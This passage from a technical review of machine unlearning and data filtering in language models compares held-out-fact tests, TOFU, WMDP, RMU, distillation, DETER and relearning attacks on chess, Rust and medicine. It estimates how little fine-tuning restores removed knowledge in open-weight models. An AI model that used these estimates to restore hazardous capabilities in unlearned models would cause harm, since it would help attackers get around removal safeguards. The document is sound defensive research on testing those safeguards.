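This means that someone who examined the parameters after unlearning could guess the answer no better than someone who had not seen them. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used the retraining test as an approximation. A high score on the held-out facts shows that information remains, but a low score doesn't prove that it is gone, because another attack might still recover it.

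They used four sets of facts:

- the years of major events in the twentieth century;
- MMLU questions in categories that share little information;
- 785 questions from the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, from which they had removed near-duplicates and questions that test skills;
- the birth years of people with randomly generated names.

They mainly used Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, which they expected to know many of the facts in the first three sets from pretraining, but they had to teach it the random birthdays by fine-tuning. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on text the model should retain, and training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not succeed by disrupting the model's answers in only one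 format. They kept only settings that lowered accuracy on retained questions by 5% or less.

The result is a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on held-out facts after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

For all the facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88%, so the methods had hidden most of the facts without removing them. The rate somewhat exaggerates how much knowledge came back, because guessing alone gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 65%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%. That is still 80% of the original's lead over guessing, so the conclusion would be the same.

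For the random birthdays, recovery was still high after RMU but fell below 35% after the other two methods. Guessing would give a rate of at least 25%, so these two methods had apparently removed most of what the model had learned. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and that such changes are easier to reverse. They warn that tests on facts taught by fine-tuning may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is on knowledge from pretraining, although they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

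The birthdays also show that a small flaw in a proxy can change the results. In an earlier version of the paper, a few of the random names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information after unlearning. When a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods. To check that the corrected facts were independent, they trained a model that had never seen the birthdays on some of them. It reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

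Deeb and Roger also made the test harder by building a model with specific facts hidden in it. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%, and then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge should still have been in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, compared with 82% on similar birthdays that the model was supposed to keep. Retraining on some of the unlearned facts raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

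Their test works for separate facts but not for a capability such as programming, because practice on one programming task makes a model better at others, so the held-out tasks would no longer be independent. Later experiments with other designs agree with their main finding. Shilov and colleagues found that a little further training reversed RMU on Wikipedia biology, and a study of Korean and arithmetic, described below, found the same weakness in three unlearning methods. These experiments trained models further on the forget domain itself, so they measured how quickly performance recovered and could not distinguish old knowledge from new learning as clearly.

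### Fictitious authors and Harry Potter

Two early proxies tested whether a model could forget particular knowledge, not whether it could lose a capability. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to remove the Harry Potter books from a model. They asked it 300 questions about the books, had GPT-4 score the answers, and used ordinary benchmarks to check for wider damage. TOFU, from 2024, consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. It uses a model fine-tuned on all the pairs and tests whether the model can be made to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors and remember the others.

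Invented authors are useful because no model can have read about them elsewhere. A researcher can also train a comparison model that has never seen the authors to be forgotten, which is rarely possible for real knowledge. But models learn TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, so Deeb and Roger's warning applies.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that such benchmarks are weak measures of progress. They surveyed 72 papers on unlearning from 2024 and found that 82% used separate sets of forget and retain questions. A method can do well on this kind of test by learning to tell the two sets apart. To show this, they wrote a filter that refuses to answer if the question or the model's answer names an author the model was supposed to forget. With the filter, the model answered every retain question correctly and refused 99.7% to 100% of the forget questions, although it had forgotten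 nothing.

They also asked two TOFU questions at once, one about an author to be forgotten and one about an author to be kept. A model trained without the first author made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. One unlearned model refused to answer either question. Another method, which uses a classifier to recognise forget questions, answered both correctly in the printed example, including the one about the author it was supposed to have forgotten. Across many pairs, these two methods did much worse on the retain questions than when those were asked alone. Plain gradient ascent, which had looked weaker on the ordinary benchmark, was hardly affected.

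The Harry Potter test has a similar weakness. Thaker and colleagues cite a study in which the unlearned model still answered accurately when given multiple-choice questions instead of sentences to complete.

These objections are weaker for the experiments on bilingual stories and Wikipedia biology. Those experiments changed the model's parameters and measured loss on ordinary text, so a filter for names could not have passed these tests. But they also used separate forget and retain test sets, and did not test requests that require both kinds of knowledge, as a question about a disease and its treatment might.

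### Korean, multiplication and distillation

Since Deeb and Roger's test doesn't work for skills, researchers need another way to recognise complete removal. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used an oracle, a comparison model that had never been trained on the forget domain. Training an oracle is practical only with a small proxy, and they chose two.

In the language experiment, the forget domain was Korean and the retain domain was English. The main model had 100 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens of each language, while the oracle trained only on the English. In the arithmetic experiment, models with 300 million parameters had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. A program generated the problems, some as equations and some as short stories about marbles or cookies, so each had a known label and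 answer. Arithmetic is one of the few proxies here that tests a skill, although the numbers were small enough for a model to memorise many of the answers.

Lee, Foote and colleagues first asked what would happen if an unlearning method worked perfectly as far as anyone could tell from the outside. They trained the main model to give the same probabilities as the oracle on both domains. The quantity to minimise was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for each token is

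D = Σ p log(p / q),

where p is the oracle's probability for each possible next token, q is the main model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. After this training it was close to zero. The researchers also trained a new model, which started from random parameters, to match the oracle in the same way.

All three models now behaved almost identically, but they responded differently to further training on the forget domain. The main model quickly regained Korean, or multiplication and division, while the new model was about as slow to learn them as the oracle. The main model had therefore kept something useful in its parameters that no exam or measurement of loss could have revealed before the extra training.

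This suggested a way to make ordinary unlearning more robust. A developer uses any post-hoc method to suppress the forget domain in a model, then distills that model by training a new one to reproduce its outputs. The new model learns the suppressed model's behavior but does not inherit the traces of the forget domain hidden in the old parameters. Only the unlearning step needs labelled text, which in these experiments was less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Distillation uses unlabelled text, so the developer does not have to classify a whole corpus.

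The researchers tried this with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retain text, and a method that pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all tokens. Before unlearning, the Korean loss was 3.47. The equal-probabilities method raised it to about 12.4, roughly the loss from a uniform guess over a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Gradient ascent raised it to between 30 and 35, depending on the settings. That is far worse than guessing, so the loss measures the suppression of Korean words more than any lack of knowledge. This illustrates why Shilov and colleagues corrected their own losses.

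With all three methods, the distilled models relearned the forget domain much more slowly than the models that had only undergone unlearning, and some were nearly as slow as the oracle. Their robustness depended on how well the initial unlearning had worked. In arithmetic, the equal-probability method left 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division, while RMU left 62% and 6.8%. Distillation after RMU gave a less robust model, probably in part because the new model copied the remaining multiplication ability.

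Distilling a model from scratch costs about as much as pretraining, so the researchers also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model's parameters and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged parameters are

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) θ(suppressed) + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how far the original parameters shrink. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the model starts again from random parameters. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more distillation, while β mattered much less. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the compute. Two methods that other researchers had designed to resist relearning lost much of their effect under longer attacks.

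The gains were smaller when Lee, Foote and colleagues moved from these proxies to WMDP and Gemma 2 2B, an existing model with two billion parameters. UNDO still slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The researchers think they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining did. Another possibility is that hazardous biology is harder to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge than Korean is from English. The experiment changed the domain, the model and the amount of distillation together, so it is unclear which of these reduced the gains.

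## How much training brings a removed domain back

Even if a model has a high loss on medical text and scores at chance on medical exams, someone other than its developer may be able to restore its medical knowledge quickly with more training, so researchers add a relearning test. They train the model on forget-domain text, regularly check its loss on other text from the same domain, and stop when that loss matches the unfiltered baseline's. The test result is the number of training tokens this took.

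The relearning test matters most for models whose weights are public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests, close accounts and decide who may fine-tune the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, train them in private and run the model without the company's filters, and the company cannot recall the copies. The main remaining obstacle is the work needed to restore the capability, which the test is meant to estimate. Unlike the held-out-facts test, it cannot distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning, but this makes no difference to an attacker who only wants the capability.

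### How the tester's choices change the answer

A weak attack makes any removal method look durable. If the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is too low, the model improves slowly, and if it is too high, training can become unstable. For each model, Rathi and Radford therefore chose the learning rate that reached the baseline in the fewest steps. Glarou and Jaggi also searched over learning rates and confirmed that the next rates below and above the one they chose were slower or failed.

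The amount of training needed also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their main models with an optimizer called Muon and found that attacking them with the more common AdamW was slower. They therefore attacked each model with the optimizer used in its pretraining. Batch size had less influence in the chess models of Marosi and Antal. When relearning took at least 25 steps, cutting the batch to a quarter of its size raised the number of tokens needed by 10% to 65%.

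What the model relearns depends on the text used to retrain it. Both medical studies trained on PubMed articles and measured loss on other PubMed articles. A model can lower this loss partly by learning how medical papers are written. Glarou and Jaggi checked what else their 521-million-parameter models had relearned by the time they reached the baseline's PubMed loss. The document-filtered model's loss on correct answers to medical questions had risen from 1.37 to 1.54 above the baseline's, so the model was slightly worse at these questions than before the attack.

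The stopping point therefore affects the measured amount of training as much as the training settings do. A tester who stops at equal PubMed loss will report much less training than one who continues until the model can answer medical questions. The medical results below use the PubMed criterion, so they probably understate the training needed to restore useful medical ability.

### Three relearning tests compared

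The table compares relearning in the two medical studies with Shilov and colleagues' test on Wikipedia biology. The shares of pretraining assume that each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 36 billion, 5.1 billion and 20.6 billion tokens. For Rathi and Radford, the table gives the training needed for relearning relative to RMU. The upper limits on the shares follow from Marosi and Antal's summary of that study, according to which relearning took less than 0.2% of pretraining tokens.

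| Study and model | Method | Tokens to reach the baseline | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford: medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | RMU | 1 (reference) | Below 0.015% |
| | Document filtering | 1.5 times RMU | Below 0.023% |
| | Loss masking | 3 times RMU | Below 0.046% |
| | Token removal | 13 times RMU | Below 0.2% |
| Shilov and colleagues: Wikipedia biology, 254 million parameters | RMU | 13 million | 0.26% |
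| | Strict filtering | 92 million | 1.8% |
| | SGTM | 92 million | 1.8% |
| Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1.03 billion parameters | Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| | RMU after document filtering | 0.15 million | 0.0007% |
| | Token removal | 0.23 million | 0.0011% |
| | DETER | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

In the first two studies, an attacker needed 7 to 13 times as many training tokens to undo the most durable pretraining methods as to undo RMU. Training undid RMU quickly despite its much higher initial medical loss, as one would expect if RMU had disrupted the model's use of medical knowledge without removing it.

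Glarou and Jaggi's results don't necessarily contradict this. They found that reversing RMU took more training than reversing document filtering, but they applied RMU to a model that had already trained on filtered data. The usual test applies it to a model that has learned the subject. Their figure therefore shows only what RMU adds to filtering, which was less than 50% more training at every model size, and isn't directly comparable with the other two RMU figures.

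The studies' results for token removal also differ. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, the attacker needed almost nine times as many tokens to bring the domain back after token removal as after document filtering, but only about twice as many in Glarou and Jaggi's. The studies differed in model size, optimizer and filter strength, and neither shows which difference was responsible.

Comparing token counts across studies is even less reliable. Reversing strict filtering of Wikipedia biology took about 900 times as many tokens as reversing document filtering of medicine, although the biology model was much smaller. This may be partly because document filtering had raised PubMed loss by only 0.21 in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, so there was little to recover.

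#### Large ratios and small costs

Reversing DETER takes 2.09 million tokens of training, about 20 times as many as reversing document filtering, but a determined attacker could easily manage either. If a medical paper contains 5,000 tokens, the attacker needs about 20 papers to reverse document filtering and about 420 to reverse DETER. Training on the 420 papers takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. A processor that performs 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about half a minute, not counting the search for a good learning rate.

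The ratio is also less exact than it looks. Each step of the attack used 40,960 tokens, so the filtered model reached the baseline after about two and a half steps and the DETER model after about 51. If the filtered model had needed one more step, the ratio would have been about 15 instead of 20. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the absolute budgets are small, and claim only that relearning takes more training with DETER under the attacks they tested.

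### Suppressing medicine throughout pretraining

DETER trains the model on the filtered corpus, but after every 50 ordinary steps it takes one suppression step on some of the most medical documents that the filter removed. This step uses gradient ascent to make the medical text less probable.

The suppression step uses five times the current learning rate, or three times in the largest model. Ordinary training then resumes and can repair some of the damage to other subjects. The method adds one extra step for every 50, which increases compute by about 2%.

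The timing of the suppression makes a large difference. After pretraining a 521-million-parameter model on filtered data, Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the same medical documents, with an added term to protect the model's other abilities. Restoring the medical knowledge then took only 1.06 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone. When they spread the suppression through pretraining instead, it took 13.5 times as many.

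Starting the suppression 60% of the way through pretraining, with the same number of suppression steps, raised the figure to 16. It also damaged biology more, with the loss on exam answers 1.02 above the baseline instead of 0.70. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training, a model may not yet represent medicine separately from other subjects, so gradient ascent disrupts features that medicine shares with them. Larger models may develop separate representations earlier, which would explain why starting early reduced durability less in them than in smaller models.

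A higher medical loss before the attack does not guarantee more durable removal. The 113-million-parameter model with shared optimizer statistics, which did badly on biology, had a PubMed loss 11.0 above the baseline, compared with 0.47 for the version with separate statistics. But reversing the removal took 1.62 times as many tokens as reversing filtering when the statistics were shared, and 1.66 times as many when they were separate. The attack eliminated nearly all the additional loss within a few steps.

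Whether DETER becomes more durable with scale depends on how one counts.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | To reverse document filtering | To reverse DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million (0.0058%) | 0.39 million (0.017%) |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 0.12 million (0.0027%) | 0.47 million (0.010%) |
| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 0.12 million (0.0012%) | 1.58 million (0.015%) |
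| 1,030 million | 20.6 billion | 0.10 million (0.0005%) | 2.09 million (0.010%) |

The number of tokens needed to reverse DETER rose more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, but pretraining grew ninefold, so the number fell somewhat as a share of pretraining. The number needed to reverse document filtering hardly changed, and its share of pretraining fell by more than a factor of ten. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, a constant share of 0.010% would mean a billion tokens of medical text, while a constant two million tokens would be trivial. Results from four models of up to about a billion parameters cannot establish whether the share or the token count is the better guide, particularly because the largest model received weaker suppression.

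DETER's advantage also depends on the measure. For the two largest models, Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08% of pretraining, or 16 million tokens for the largest model. By then, the DETER models were still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered models, but no worse than the models trained with token removal. Combining suppression with token removal might do better than either method alone, but Glarou and Jaggi did not test this.

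### Skills that a model partly learns from other text

Medical text contains so many skills and facts that it is hard to tell what a filtered model has already learned from the rest of its data. In a November 2026 preprint, Marosi and Antal studied narrower skills that a program could identify exactly. They withheld training on chess moves made in check and on turns in the board game Othello when a player has no legal move and must pass. In SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters, they withheld the digits that close rings of atoms. They also tested nested brackets and several skills and facts in web text, such as subject–verb agreement and the capitals of countries.

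Their main method, target thinning, is loss masking with an adjustable strength. The model trains to predict a fraction f of the tokens that belong to the skill, from none (f = 0) to all (f = 1).

One chess study compared models at the same background loss, which is the loss on everything except the withheld targets, to separate the effect of withholding a skill from that of being a weaker model overall. A model trained with only 10% of the in-check moves had to reach a background loss 0.29 to 0.49 lower than a model trained with all of them before it handled check equally well. This delay was about the same in models from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing the same number of randomly chosen moves caused no delay. Filtering out whole games that contained a check had 78% to 87% of the effect of removing individual in-check moves until the same share remained.

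#### Effective supervision

A model trained on fewer examples of a skill can make up for some of the missing ones with related text. Marosi and Antal call this contribution the corpus support, τ, and measure it relative to what the skill's own examples add. If τ is 0.15, the rest of the corpus contributes as much as 15% of the skill's examples would.

Their derivation treats the model's prediction as a weighted average of what it learned from the two sources. For one chess position, let O(f) be the odds of a legal escape, meaning the probability of a legal move divided by the probability of a move that leaves the king in danger. At a fixed background loss, these odds lie on a straight line between those of a model trained on none of the in-check moves and those of a model trained on all of them:

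O(f) = f × O(1) + (1 − f) × O(0).

They define τ so that O(0)/O(1) = τ/(1 + τ). Dividing the first equation by O(1) then gives the effective supervision,

O(f)/O(1) = (f + τ)/(1 + τ).

The natural logarithm of this ratio is the model's deficit in logits, the unit for the logarithm of odds. In chess, τ was about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 and fell to about 0.015 at a loss of 1.85. For a model that kept a tenth of the in-check moves, this gives:

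- with τ = 0.15, ln(0.25/1.15) ≈ −1.5 logits;
- with τ = 0.015, ln(0.115/1.015) ≈ −2.2 logits.

Suppose the fully trained model gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a legal escape. The thinned model would give odds of about 4.3 to 1 (81%) in the first case and about 2.3 to 1 (69%) in the second. In practice, the fully trained model's odds also rise during training, so a thinned model can get better at escaping check and still fall further behind.

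Scores pooled over many positions shift less than this. When a model is almost certain of a legal move, even a large change in the odds barely changes the probability, so including such positions reduces the pooled shift. In chess, the pooled shift was about 0.55 to 0.67 times the shift at a single position. For f = 0.1, the average measured shift was −1.07 logits in the 9.7-million-parameter models and −1.32 in a 64-million-parameter model, which was measured only at low background losses.

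In the smaller chess models, the formula predicted the pooled shifts with a typical error of 0.039 logits. This is a strong result because the researchers estimated τ only from models trained on all or none of the in-check moves, not from the thinned ones. In 7-billion-parameter models that kept 30% of the targets stating a country's capital, the typical error was 0.14 logits, compared with 0.61 when the researchers ignored corpus support.

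The formula was less accurate for other skills. It missed by 0.26 to 0.80 logits for five skills in small models, and by 1.7 logits for a skill with nested brackets. Marosi and Antal had to fit extra parameters to each skill to describe those results. The other skills show the same kind of delay, but the exact formula is well supported only for check in chess and for capitals.

#### What was missing from the chess models

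The researchers also trained models on games in which no check occurred. These models still learned to judge replies to check. At the first check of an unfamiliar game, they ranked the move actually played above every other legal reply in 65% to 68% of cases. Fully trained models did so in 68% to 71% of cases, and random choice would pick that move in 29%.

Models that had seen checks but never trained on the replies mainly lacked the rule that the player must respond. They put about half of their probability on moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check. When the researchers restored the in-check targets for a 64-million-parameter model, the first million tokens moved a third of the probability away from such moves. The ranking among the legal replies hardly changed, so the training had added a restriction to knowledge the model already had.

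The molecular models relearned even faster from a lower starting point. A model that had never trained to close rings gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after the targets returned, the probability was 0.36, so a score near zero can be very easy to raise.

However, relearning was sometimes narrow. After training on 3,072 replies to knight checks, a small chess model handled other knight checks much better. It became slightly worse at positions where the only legal reply was to block the check, which is impossible against a knight.

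### The cost of relearning a withheld skill

Unlike the medical studies, Marosi and Antal measured relearning by dividing the tokens needed to relearn a skill by the tokens that an untrained model of the same size needs to reach the same standard. A result of 1% therefore means 1% of the untrained model's tokens, not 1% of pretraining.

From the most advanced checkpoint of each chess run, relearning took 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens needed from scratch. This range excludes 50 steps that the researchers spent rebuilding the optimizer's running statistics before they restored the withheld moves. Counting those steps, which used none of the withheld moves, raises the range to 3.1% to 7.5%. The lower range is the better guide to how much forget-domain text an attacker has to find, and the higher range to how much training the attacker has to do.

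#### The permuted-rule control

Trained models may relearn quickly because they are prepared for the skill or because they learn anything quickly. The false chess rule can help distinguish these explanations because it is as hard for an untrained model to learn as the true one. Models that had already learned chess without the in-check moves needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as the true one.

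Both explanations are partly right. At their most advanced checkpoint, 9.7-million-parameter models learned the true rule with about 0.8% of the tokens needed from scratch. The false rule took about 12.7 times as many tokens as the true one, or roughly 10% of the from-scratch amount. Training had therefore made the models about ten times faster at learning even an arbitrary new rule, and another 12.7 times faster at learning the true one. In a 7-billion-parameter model, learning a false assignment of capitals to countries took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true one, compared with 1.3 times when training from scratch.

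#### Predicting the cost

The best predictor of cost was how far a model had progressed beyond the point at which ordinary training would have given it the skill. To measure this, Marosi and Antal took a normally trained model of the same size and background loss and recorded how many logits its skill was above the required standard. They call this the surplus, s. Once the surplus is positive, the cost as a fraction of training from scratch is approximately

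cost = 10^(a − b × s).

For chess, a is −0.53 and b is 1.12, so the retraining needed is about 30% when the surplus is zero, 2.2% when it is one logit and 0.17% when it is two. The retraining needed also fell about tenfold per logit in web text, but only fourfold in molecular strings. In Othello, models learned to pass within about eight steps at most stages of training, which was too quick to fit a useful curve.

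The model's own score on the withheld skill was almost useless for predicting how much training would bring the skill back. Among models with scores near the minimum, it correctly identified which of a pair would need more training 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while the measure based on a normally trained model was right 85% of the time. When two filtered models fail the same test, a developer cannot tell from their scores which would relearn the subject faster.

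#### Capitals and Rust at 7 billion parameters

For capitals, the researchers restored the withheld targets at six checkpoints in each of two training runs. From the last checkpoint, the models reached the required standard with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens needed when training from scratch, or about 30 million and 18 million tokens of ordinary web text. From the three earliest checkpoints, neither model reached the standard before the experiment ended.

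Filtering in the Rust experiment removed whole documents and left 3% of the Rust text in the corpus. The filtered model correctly predicted 52% of the words and symbols that required knowledge of Rust, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model. The researchers then continued training the filtered model on the unfiltered corpus. It closed half of this gap after 9.4 million tokens, or 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Rust made up only 0.22% of the corpus, so the model had read about 21,000 tokens of Rust by then.

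That figure leaves out the 259,000 Rust tokens that had slipped through the filter earlier. Including them, the model had trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at the same accuracy. A chess experiment also supports the idea that leaks reduce the training needed to relearn a domain. Models trained with 3% of the in-check moves left in the data needed a quarter as much retraining to recover the skill as models trained with none.

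Writing working programs took much longer to recover than predicting Rust terms.

| Tokens of unfiltered text | Gap in predicting Rust terms | Rust completions that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18% |
| 9.4 million | Half closed | – |
| 40 million | Three quarters closed | – |
| 126 million | – | 20% |
| 252 million | – | 29% |
| 341 million | Nine tenths closed | – |
| 500 million | 95% closed | 37% |

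The unfiltered model also continued training on the same text, and by the end 41% of its completions compiled. At 40 million tokens, the filtered model's compile rate had hardly moved, but a tester who measured only term prediction could have stopped there and concluded that most of the ability had returned. The medical result was similar, in that models' loss on papers recovered before their ability to answer questions did.

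The full run of 500 million tokens equaled 13% of the model's original training. Marosi and Antal contrast this with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models resisted an attack that used only 0.055% of their pretraining tokens.

#### Filtering compared with unlearning

Marosi and Antal also removed the ability to respond to check from models that had already learned it, using gradient ascent, a method like RMU, or further training without the in-check moves. To compare these fairly with models that had never trained on the skill, they counted tokens from the point where both put the same probability on legal moves. The models that had never trained on the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as the others needed to relearn it. Pretraining methods had a similar advantage over RMU in medicine and Wikipedia biology.

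The models that had unlearned the skill by gradient ascent recovered most of it within 12 steps of training on other chess positions, with no in-check targets. An attacker may therefore be able to reverse some kinds of unlearning without any text from the forget domain. Withholding had a similar advantage for molecular strings, at 4 to 11 times. Its advantage was small or absent for subject–verb agreement, where unlearning had lowered the skill less than withholding had.

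Chess models could also relearn the skill when the researchers trained only one upper layer or a small set of added parameters, though this took 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as training the whole network. The researchers could also save the weight change from relearning at one checkpoint and add it to later checkpoints of the same run, which then handled check much better without any further training. Adding the change to a model that had started from different random weights had no effect. If this also works for larger models and subjects, one person could do the relearning and share the result with anyone who has a later version of the same model.

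### Why the deficit grows while relearning gets cheaper

Rathi and Radford found that the compute slowdown from filtering grew with model size, which suggests that filtering becomes more effective in larger models. But relearning the domain took fewer tokens relative to pretraining as models grew, which suggests that filtering also becomes easier to reverse.

Marosi and Antal argue that general progress both widens the deficit and reduces the training needed to restore the skill. As a chess model improves, a fully trained version gets better at escaping check much faster than a version trained without the in-check moves, so τ falls. But the filtered model also gains more of the knowledge that the skill depends on, so it has less left to learn. A strong player who has never heard that a king in check must escape would lose far more ground to other strong players than a beginner would to other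 beginners, but could use the rule well as soon as someone explained it.

The smallest chess models show both trends. As background loss fell from about 2.2 to 1.8, the number of tokens needed for relearning fell from 24% to 0.8% of the number needed from scratch. As the loss fell from 2.35 to 1.85, τ fell from about 0.076 to 0.015. For a model with none of the in-check moves, the deficit at each position is ln(τ/(1 + τ)), so it grew from about 2.7 to 4.2 logits.

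The formula also implies that a leaky filter can produce only a limited deficit. If a tenth of the examples remain, the deficit cannot exceed ln(10), or about 2.3 logits, however small τ becomes. With τ at 0.015, it is already 2.2. The deficit can keep growing for long only if the filter removes almost every example, and even then the text needed to close it may become a smaller share of training.

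This account fits Rathi and Radford's results, but Marosi and Antal did not test it on medicine. Their relation concerns progress in general, and size alone had a weaker effect. At the same surplus, a model with ten times as many parameters needed about half the share of the tokens. When they removed astronomy, Rust or Chinese from models of 20 million to 300 million parameters, the share needed to close half the gap was mostly between 1.9% and 7.5% and showed no trend with size.

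Their 7-billion-parameter models had also trained on fewer than 4 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter instead of the usual 20. If the relation continues to hold, longer training would widen such a model's deficit and further reduce the training needed to relearn the domain, but this extrapolates well beyond the tested range.

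## Proxy domains taken from weapons-related fields

Medicine and chess are so unrelated to weapons that a removal method could work on both and still fail on hazardous knowledge. A few research groups have therefore chosen proxies closely related to the hazard, such as advanced virology and computer intrusion techniques. Most of this knowledge is public and has legitimate uses, but someone planning an attack would also need some of it.

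### How WMDP approximates hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known proxy of this kind. At the time, companies and governments kept their tests of dangerous capabilities private, and each test covered only a few scenarios. Outside researchers had no shared test for comparing unlearning methods.

Academics and technical consultants in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry wrote the four-choice questions. They started from threat models, which describe how an attacker might use a language model at each stage of a project, and based the questions on what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop.

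Li and colleagues divided knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general textbook knowledge, which a model should keep. The highest is hazardous information, which they would not publish. WMDP covers the middle level, with questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous information. If the hazardous information were how to open a particular bank vault, for example, a precursor might be research on locks of that type, a neighbour might be a less sensitive question about vaults, and a component might be how one part of the mechanism works. Li and colleagues expected a method that removed the middle level to also remove much of the highest.

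They mainly chose offensive knowledge, because removing defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety, from a model would harm legitimate users. They also removed sensitive items to comply with United States export controls.

The published WMDP benchmark has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 cover biology and the other 2,395 cover cybersecurity and chemistry. An early announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, listed 4,157 questions and called the accompanying unlearning method CUT instead of RMU, so early scores may not be comparable with later ones.

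Li and colleagues also assembled two collections of biology papers for training, one with 24,453 papers on the subjects to forget and the other with 66,360 on general biology to retain. The forget collection includes papers that the question writers used as sources. A removal method that uses this collection therefore targets texts that the test questions were based on, an advantage that a developer facing a real hazard might not have.

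### The first RMU result

RMU first appeared in the same paper. Let h(x) be the internal representation of a text x at one layer of the model during unlearning, and h₀(x) the representation in the original model. RMU adjusts the parameters to minimise

‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²,

where u is a fixed random vector, c sets its length, and α sets how much weight the retain text receives. The first term scrambles forget text, and the second protects retain text.

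RMU greatly lowered WMDP scores and mostly preserved performance on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Scores on general biology and computer science changed little, but scores on introductory virology and computer security fell. Of the subjects RMU was meant to preserve, these two are the closest to what it was meant to remove. Li and colleagues acknowledged that unlearning could harm defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity. They suggested offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers.

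They also reported that neither linear probes nor adversarial prompts recovered the lost knowledge. These tests were reasonable for the setting they had in mind, where a company keeps the weights private and removes the hazardous knowledge after any fine-tuning by customers. The tests provide much weaker evidence about a model whose weights are public. Deeb and Roger later fine-tuned unlearned models and recovered most of the knowledge.

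Li and colleagues were sceptical of filtering pretraining data, partly because attackers could restore the information by fine-tuning. In later experiments that tested both methods against this attack, post-hoc unlearning was more vulnerable than filtering.

### A filter for a 6.9-billion-parameter model

The most thorough of these experiments was *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. By the usual approximation, each model took nearly 60 times as much compute as Rathi and Radford's largest. The last 50 billion tokens included extra scientific papers and exam-style material, partly to raise the unfiltered model's score on the biology questions in WMDP. The researchers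 trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on those questions, and spent the rest of their compute on filtered versions. A compute contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining runs, which shows why few academic groups test filtering on a baseline this capable.

The filter had three steps:

1. A language model read 15,231 of the forget papers and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The researchers kept 6,178 terms, all of which appeared often enough in forget papers relative to general biology papers.
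2. A program flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. This came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase.
3. A classifier read the flagged documents and returned the ones it judged harmless to the training data.

The expert labels covered only scientific papers, but the corpus also contained news, lectures and exam questions. The researchers prepared the classifier for these formats by having a language model rewrite papers in them and by adding web pages that another model had labelled.

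The study compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter omitted the classifier and deleted every flagged document. The weak filter did the same in the main phase of training but used the classifier in the final phase, where it deleted 4.96% of documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

Both versions deleted a lot of harmless text. On a test set that included web pages, the term list flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Glarou and Jaggi chose almost the same balance of recall and precision for medicine.

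### Questions that a model can answer without reading them

O'Brien and colleagues found that WMDP overstates what models know about biology. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. Three large language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the answer options without the questions.

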